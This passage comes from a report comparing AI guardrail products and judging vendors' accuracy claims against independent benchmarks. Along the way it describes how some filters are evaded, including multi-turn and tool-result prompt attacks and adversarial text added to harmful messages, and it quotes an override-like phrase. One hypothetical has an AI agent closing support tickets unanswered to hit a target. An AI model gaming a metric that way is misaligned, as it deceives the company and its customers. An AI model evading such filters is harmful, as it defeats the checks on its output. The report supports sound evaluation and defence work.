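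The checks also operate in what AWS calls "detect mode only", which means they return a finding but don't block anything. The employee with eight months' service would still see the wrong answer unless a developer had written code to stop or correct it. The checks don't detect prompt injection or off-topic answers, for which AWS directs customers to its other filters. They work only in US English and only on complete responses, so an application can't check an answer while the model is still writing it.

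### What "up to 88%" and "up to 99%" measure

Amazon's best-known figure for its filters, 88%, dates back at least to 28 March 2025, but descriptions of what it measures have varied. In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025), AWS said the safeguards help customers block "up to 88%" of harmful text and images. In April, AWS said the same product detects harmful content with up to 88% *accuracy*. The June walkthrough that HKU SPACE AI Hub reposted described it as blocking up to 88% *more* harmful content. By April 2026, AWS was again using the figure for the share of harmful content blocked.

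These are three different claims. Take 1,000 harmful images and 1,000 harmless ones:

- A filter that blocks 88% of harmful content stops 880 of the harmful images.
- A filter with 88% accuracy makes the right decision on 1,760 of the 2,000 images. It could do that by stopping only 800 of the harmful ones and letting through 960 of the harmless ones.
- If a model's own training would have stopped 500 of the harmful images, a filter that blocks 88% more brings the total to 940.

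The 2025 announcements and the product page don't make clear which one Amazon measured, and they give no test method, dataset or false positive rate. "Up to" also sets only an upper limit, so the claim could still be true if a customer's filter stopped only half of all harmful content.

The 99% figure is for Automated Reasoning checks. AWS called it "verification accuracy" in the title of its launch post, but described it more fully in its notice of 6 August 2025 as "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". A buyer worried about hallucinations would want to know how many *incorrect* responses the checks detect. If a chatbot gave 900 correct answers and 100 false ones, a checker that recognised 99% of the correct answers would approve 891 of them, but it could catch 95 of the false ones or only five.

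Amazon may instead mean that 99% of the answers it marks as valid are correct. That would be more useful, because Amazon would then approve few false answers, but a very strict checker could reach 99% by approving hardly any answers. AWS doesn't explain in the notice or the launch post how it tested the checks or which kind of accuracy it calculated.

Amazon's published figure for hallucinations caught is "over 75%" in applications that summarise documents or look things up before answering, according to the walkthrough reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub. The walkthrough gives no test method for this figure either. If the figure is accurate, up to a quarter of hallucinated answers in these applications still reach the user.

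### From single messages to whole sessions

Filters that judge one message at a time can miss an attack spread over several. On 29 November 2026 Amazon announced "stateful" guardrails, which also use the application's instructions and earlier parts of the conversation. According to AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026), the first of two new checks looks for prompt attacks that build up over several turns or are hidden in tool results. The context should also reduce false alarms over messages such as "Ignore the generated files", which looks like an attempt to override a model's instructions but is a normal request to a coding agent.

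The second check examines users' prompts and an agent's tool calls for security threats, such as a connection to a known malicious address or a command that could expose passwords. The preview is available only in two US regions and only to customers Amazon approves. The announcement included no performance figures.

Both checks run through an interface that doesn't block, pass or redact content, according to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*. If the security check flags a tool call, the application can stop it, ask the user to confirm it, or just log it, which would record the password theft without preventing it.

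Amazon sells a separate service, Greenlight, that uses logic to stop an agent. Pogorelec (2026) reported on 2 December, in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, that the service, also in preview, checks each tool call against a company's approved policies and blocks any that break them. A language model drafts the policies from the company's documents and logs, and people approve them. Greenlight enforces the policies outside the agent's own software, so the agent can't change them.

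Greenlight's task is probably easier than that of the HR chatbot's checker. A tool call specifies the tool and the values to send, which leaves less for a language model to misread than a sentence about parental leave. The lender or airline using Greenlight still has to get the rules right.

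## Vendors' claims, independent tests and the meaning of "safe AI"

Amazon published its 88% and 99% figures without a test method, so buyers can't check them. Academic researchers and a rival vendor have tested several of the same products and published their methods. The same product can stop nearly every harmful request in one test and hardly any in another.

### Rules from eight fields

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 filters against rules from eight fields, including finance, law, education and cybersecurity. They used language models to extract over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents, then had models with few built-in limits write messages that broke those rules. They added about as many harmless messages, making most of them by changing a harmful message as little as possible. A filter that reacts only to alarming words would do badly on such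 pairs.

The finance rules cover insider trading, money laundering and similar misconduct. They came from bodies such as the US Treasury and FINRA, which oversees American brokers. For each of the 706 rules, Kang and colleagues generated five harmful and five harmless requests, then reworded the harmful ones to sound well-intentioned.

The table gives each filter's block rate and its F1 score, both out of 100. F1 combines the block rate with precision, the share of blocked items that are harmful, and is low if either is low:

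*F1 = 2 × precision × block rate / (precision + block rate)*

| Source of the rules | Llama Guard 4 (block rate / F1) | Azure (block rate / F1) | Bedrock (block rate / F1) | IBM's Granite Guardian 3B (block rate / F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 60.6 / 58.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 53.0 / 64.1 | 86.0 / 90.4 |
| Law | 65.8 / 56.6 | 0.3 / 0.6 | 33.1 / 46.0 | 74.3 / 80.2 |
| Education | 23.1 / 33.5 | 1.8 / 3.3 | 43.9 / 56.7 | 84.4 / 80.0 |
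| Cybersecurity | 75.9 / 83.5 | 1.8 / 3.3 | 79.7 / 80.2 | 90.0 / 85.0 |
| EU AI Act | 3.8 / 5.3 | 1.3 / 2.5 | 27.1 / 28.3 | 79.3 / 67.9 |

Azure stopped none of the harmful finance requests. None of its four standard categories covers financial crime. Kang and colleagues ran every product at its default settings, so the table shows what customers get before they write their own policies. A bank could have built a custom category in Azure or added denied topics in Bedrock. Even on social media, the kind of content Microsoft first sold Azure's product for, its block rate was only 11% to 13%, though many of the social media rules concern spam, impersonation or copyright.

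F1 scores can also mislead. On a test set that is half harmful, a filter that blocked everything would score 66.7, which is more than Bedrock's 64.1 for finance. Yet Bedrock's F1 score and block rate together imply that it wrongly blocked only roughly 12% of the harmless finance requests, compared with about 47% for Llama Guard 4. Llama Guard 2 had a higher block rate than either, at 83%, but by the same calculation it wrongly blocked about 74% of the harmless requests.

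A good score on ordinary messages is also a poor guide to how well a filter resists deliberate attacks. Kang and colleagues attacked five other filters by adding misleading text to harmful messages that all five had caught. WildGuard and the larger version of Granite Guardian had nearly equal F1 scores for finance, 86.5 and 85.0, but the attacks got past WildGuard 4% of the time and Granite Guardian 84%. The attack test didn't include Llama Guard, Azure or Bedrock.

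Two of the nine authors list an affiliation with Virtue AI, an AI security company that also helped fund the work. None of the 19 filters is Virtue AI's.

### A vendor tests its rivals

In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) tested all five products alongside a guardrail from Enkrypt AI, a competitor where all five authors work. They used five sets of harmless prompts and five sets of attacks, and they or their colleagues had compiled three of the attack sets.

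The scores are F1 again, this time out of 1. On a harmless set a high score means that the product let most prompts through, and on an attack set it means that the product stopped most of them. These are the results for two sets of each kind:

| Product | Harmless prompts that sound harmful | Popular ChatGPT prompts | Harmful requests (SAGE) | Advanced jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 0.077 |
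| Bedrock | 0.938 | 0.112 | 0.922 | 0.994 |
| Guardrails AI | 0.917 | 0.777 | 0.600 | 0.662 |
| Llama Guard | 0.971 | 0.972 | 0.897 | 0.622 |
| NeMo Guardrails with GPT-4o mini | 0.928 | 0.900 | 0.978 | 0.974 |
| Enkrypt AI | 0.920 | 0.993 | 0.904 | 0.986 |

Bedrock blocked almost all the advanced jailbreaks, but it also blocked almost all the popular ChatGPT prompts. If every prompt in that set was harmless, a score of 0.112 means Bedrock let only about 6% through. Many of these prompts ask the chatbot to play a role, such as a travel guide. Jailbreaks often do the same, so Bedrock's prompt-attack filter may have misclassified the harmless prompts as attacks.

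Azure had the opposite problem. It let through practically every harmless prompt in these two sets, but if SAGE contained only harmful requests, it caught about one in 200 of them. A filter that blocked nothing would also have scored 1.000 on the harmless prompts.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that a guardrail that lets less harm through must block more harmless text, reduce the quality of answers or add delay. This is usually true when a customer makes a single filter stricter, but it is less convincing as a rule for choosing between products. Enkrypt's guardrail beat Guardrails AI's on all ten sets and was faster, so a buyer who switched to Enkrypt's would have lost nothing that the test measured.

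Enkrypt had an obvious interest in that result, though NeMo Guardrails scored higher than its product on SAGE, a dataset that Enkrypt's staff had helped to build. NeMo Guardrails took between 0.7 and 1 second per check, against about 0.05 seconds for Enkrypt's guardrail. The score for Guardrails AI depends on which of its many validators the testers chose.

### A broader comparison in 2026

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom works for a guardrail vendor, tested 33 systems in *BELLS-O*. To test input checks, they used 1,100 harmful prompts, 100 in each of 11 categories, and 300 harmless ones. They left out borderline cases and ran most systems five times.

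Llama Guard 4 stopped 70.4% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones. Azure's text filter stopped 52.9% and 1.7%, though its figures come from a single run. Qwen3Guard, an open filter from the Chinese company Alibaba, did best, stopping 94.9% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones.

Waibl and colleagues found that a general model could be used instead of a specialised filter. They asked OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b whether each prompt was harmful, and it caught 93.5% of the harmful ones, with a false positive rate of 0.3%. However, it took about 0.7 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.2 for Qwen3Guard.

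Bedrock, NeMo Guardrails and the Guardrails AI library don't appear in these rankings. Guardrails AI published a benchmark of 24 guardrails in 2025, and Waibl and colleagues point out that the company's own products came top in most categories.

### Why one percentage cannot describe a product

Azure's 52.9% is an average of very uneven results. Azure caught 93% of the prompts about sexual content but only 7% of those about hacking and other cyber offences. It caught an average of 87% in the four test categories closest to its own (hate speech, sexual content, self-harm and physical harm) and 34% in the other seven. Both averages are accurate, so Microsoft could advertise 87% while a competitor quoted 34% from the same test.

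False positive rates depend just as much on the harmless prompts in the test. Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, wrongly blocked 20% of the ordinary harmless prompts that Waibl and colleagues gave it and 82% of the harmless prompts written like jailbreaks. A filter can also reach a high block rate by flagging nearly everything. In *Omni-UBench* (2026), one model scored 80.3 for safety but only 34.5 for utility because it flagged so many harmless queries.

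Filters also do worse on jobs they weren't built for. Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of one set of violations in *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), but only 54% of the attacks in a test of AI agents, at similar false positive rates. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), from Microsoft, tested three open guardrails on 13 datasets, several of which consist of prompt injections. The guardrails missed between 46% and 59% of the harmful items on average. The best of the three, Qwen3Guard, had missed only about 5% in the test by Waibl and colleagues.

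Even a figure that was correct at launch may later become wrong. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied filters that read a language model's internal activity. In the worst case, a filter set to block 1% of harmless prompts blocked 15% after the model was updated, although it still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before.

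Harmful requests are also much rarer in real traffic than in most test sets. Suppose a company receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its guardrail blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones, rates close to NVIDIA's best result from 2023.

| | Requests | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 1,998 | 97,902 |
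| Total | 100,000 | 2,097 | 97,903 |

Only 99 of the 2,097 blocks are correct, or just under 5%. In a test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, the same guardrail would make 101 blocks, and 98% of them would be correct. The share of harmful requests is an assumption. In an application that attracts more abuse, where 5% of requests were harmful, about 72% of the blocks would be correct.

If one in a thousand of a company's requests is harmful, its guardrail needs a false positive rate of about 0.1% for even half its blocks to be correct. The company may struggle to measure that rate. Faulkner and colleagues note that privacy rules and contracts often prevent staff from reading customers' messages, so staff can see that a guardrail blocked a message but can't check whether the block was correct.

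### Sharing the credit with the model

Block rates can also overstate how much a guardrail stops, because they may include requests that the guardrail let through and the model then refused. Researchers usually report only the combined total.

In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (August 2026), Zhang, Guan and colleagues counted the two kinds of refusal separately, which was easy because the guardrail's stock refusal always had the same wording. They tested WildGuard in front of two models, with 100 harmful prompts in each setting.

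When WildGuard received the messages as an attacker had sent them, it blocked 28 to 30 out of 100 and the models refused another 34 to 44, so WildGuard accounted for 41% to 45% of the refusals. Its share fell to 0% when the harmful content didn't reach it, and rose to 99% when the researchers gave it information that no guardrail in real use would have. A table of total refusals alone would not show these differences.

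These results come from one guardrail and two models, so the percentages won't carry over to other products. The share of refusals also doesn't measure how much harm was prevented, since the model might have refused many of the blocked requests anyway. But the count takes little work, and a vendor that quotes a block rate for a whole application could easily publish the rate without its product as well, as NVIDIA did in 2023.

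### What "safe" covers on a product page

Vendors use "safe" about as broadly as "guardrail". They may call a reply unsafe because it contains an insult, instructions for a crime, a customer's email address or a wrong deadline for an insurance claim, or because a customer-service bot has remarked on the weather. All of these faults are in the text, so a filter can look for them, sometimes with the help of a source document or a written rule.

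Many researchers also use "safe AI" to mean a system that won't pursue goals its developers didn't intend. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to reduce the number of open support tickets, and the agent closes them unanswered. Its messages to customers could be polite, on topic and free of private data, so a content filter would pass them all.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four risks to society as a whole. Waibl and colleagues included three in their test: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offences and harmful manipulation. They called the fourth, loss of control over an AI system, "not applicable" to this kind of software.

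"Safe" in this sense also doesn't cover who may see which data. If an employee asks an HR chatbot for a colleague's salary, the answer may be accurate and courteous, but whether it is acceptable depends on who is asking. A filter that masks every salary would protect the colleague but also hide salaries from the payroll staff who need them.

According to *AI Guardrails Are Not Access Controls* (Alspach, 2026), Mateo Barraza, chief executive of CyberQP, warned at a trade conference in August that people sometimes assume AI providers have built access controls into their models. CyberQP sells access controls, so the warning also promotes its product. Barraza was talking about the limits trained into general AI models, not the five products, but the distinction between guardrails and access controls applies to them too, because a filter that scans a message has no information about what the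 sender is allowed to see.

### What buyers may conclude

These tests did not measure what people believe about the software. The argument in this report that the marketing misleads buyers or the public therefore rests on the wording of product pages and a few anecdotes such as Barraza's.

A developer may take the word "aligned" on NVIDIA's product page to mean that a chatbot follows company policy. Someone who has read about AI companies' struggles with misaligned models could reasonably think that NVIDIA is selling a solution to that problem. A figure such as "up to 88%" adds to the confusion because it looks like a measure of how safe the whole application is.

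Few buyers are likely to be fooled, because most of the people who install these products are developers, who can test them and will soon notice if customers complain about blocked messages. The word "guardrail" is also fairly modest, since people don't expect a roadside barrier to steer the car.

Vendors can also reply that they tell customers their product is one layer among several, as NVIDIA does in its paper and AWS does in its documentation. A developer who reads these documents has had fair warning, but the manager who approves the purchase and the students who use a school's chatbot may never see them.

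Vendors could easily word their claims more carefully. Microsoft, for example, could say on its sales page that the standard text filter looks for only four kinds of harm, and that customers worried about fraud, hacking or access to data will need something else.
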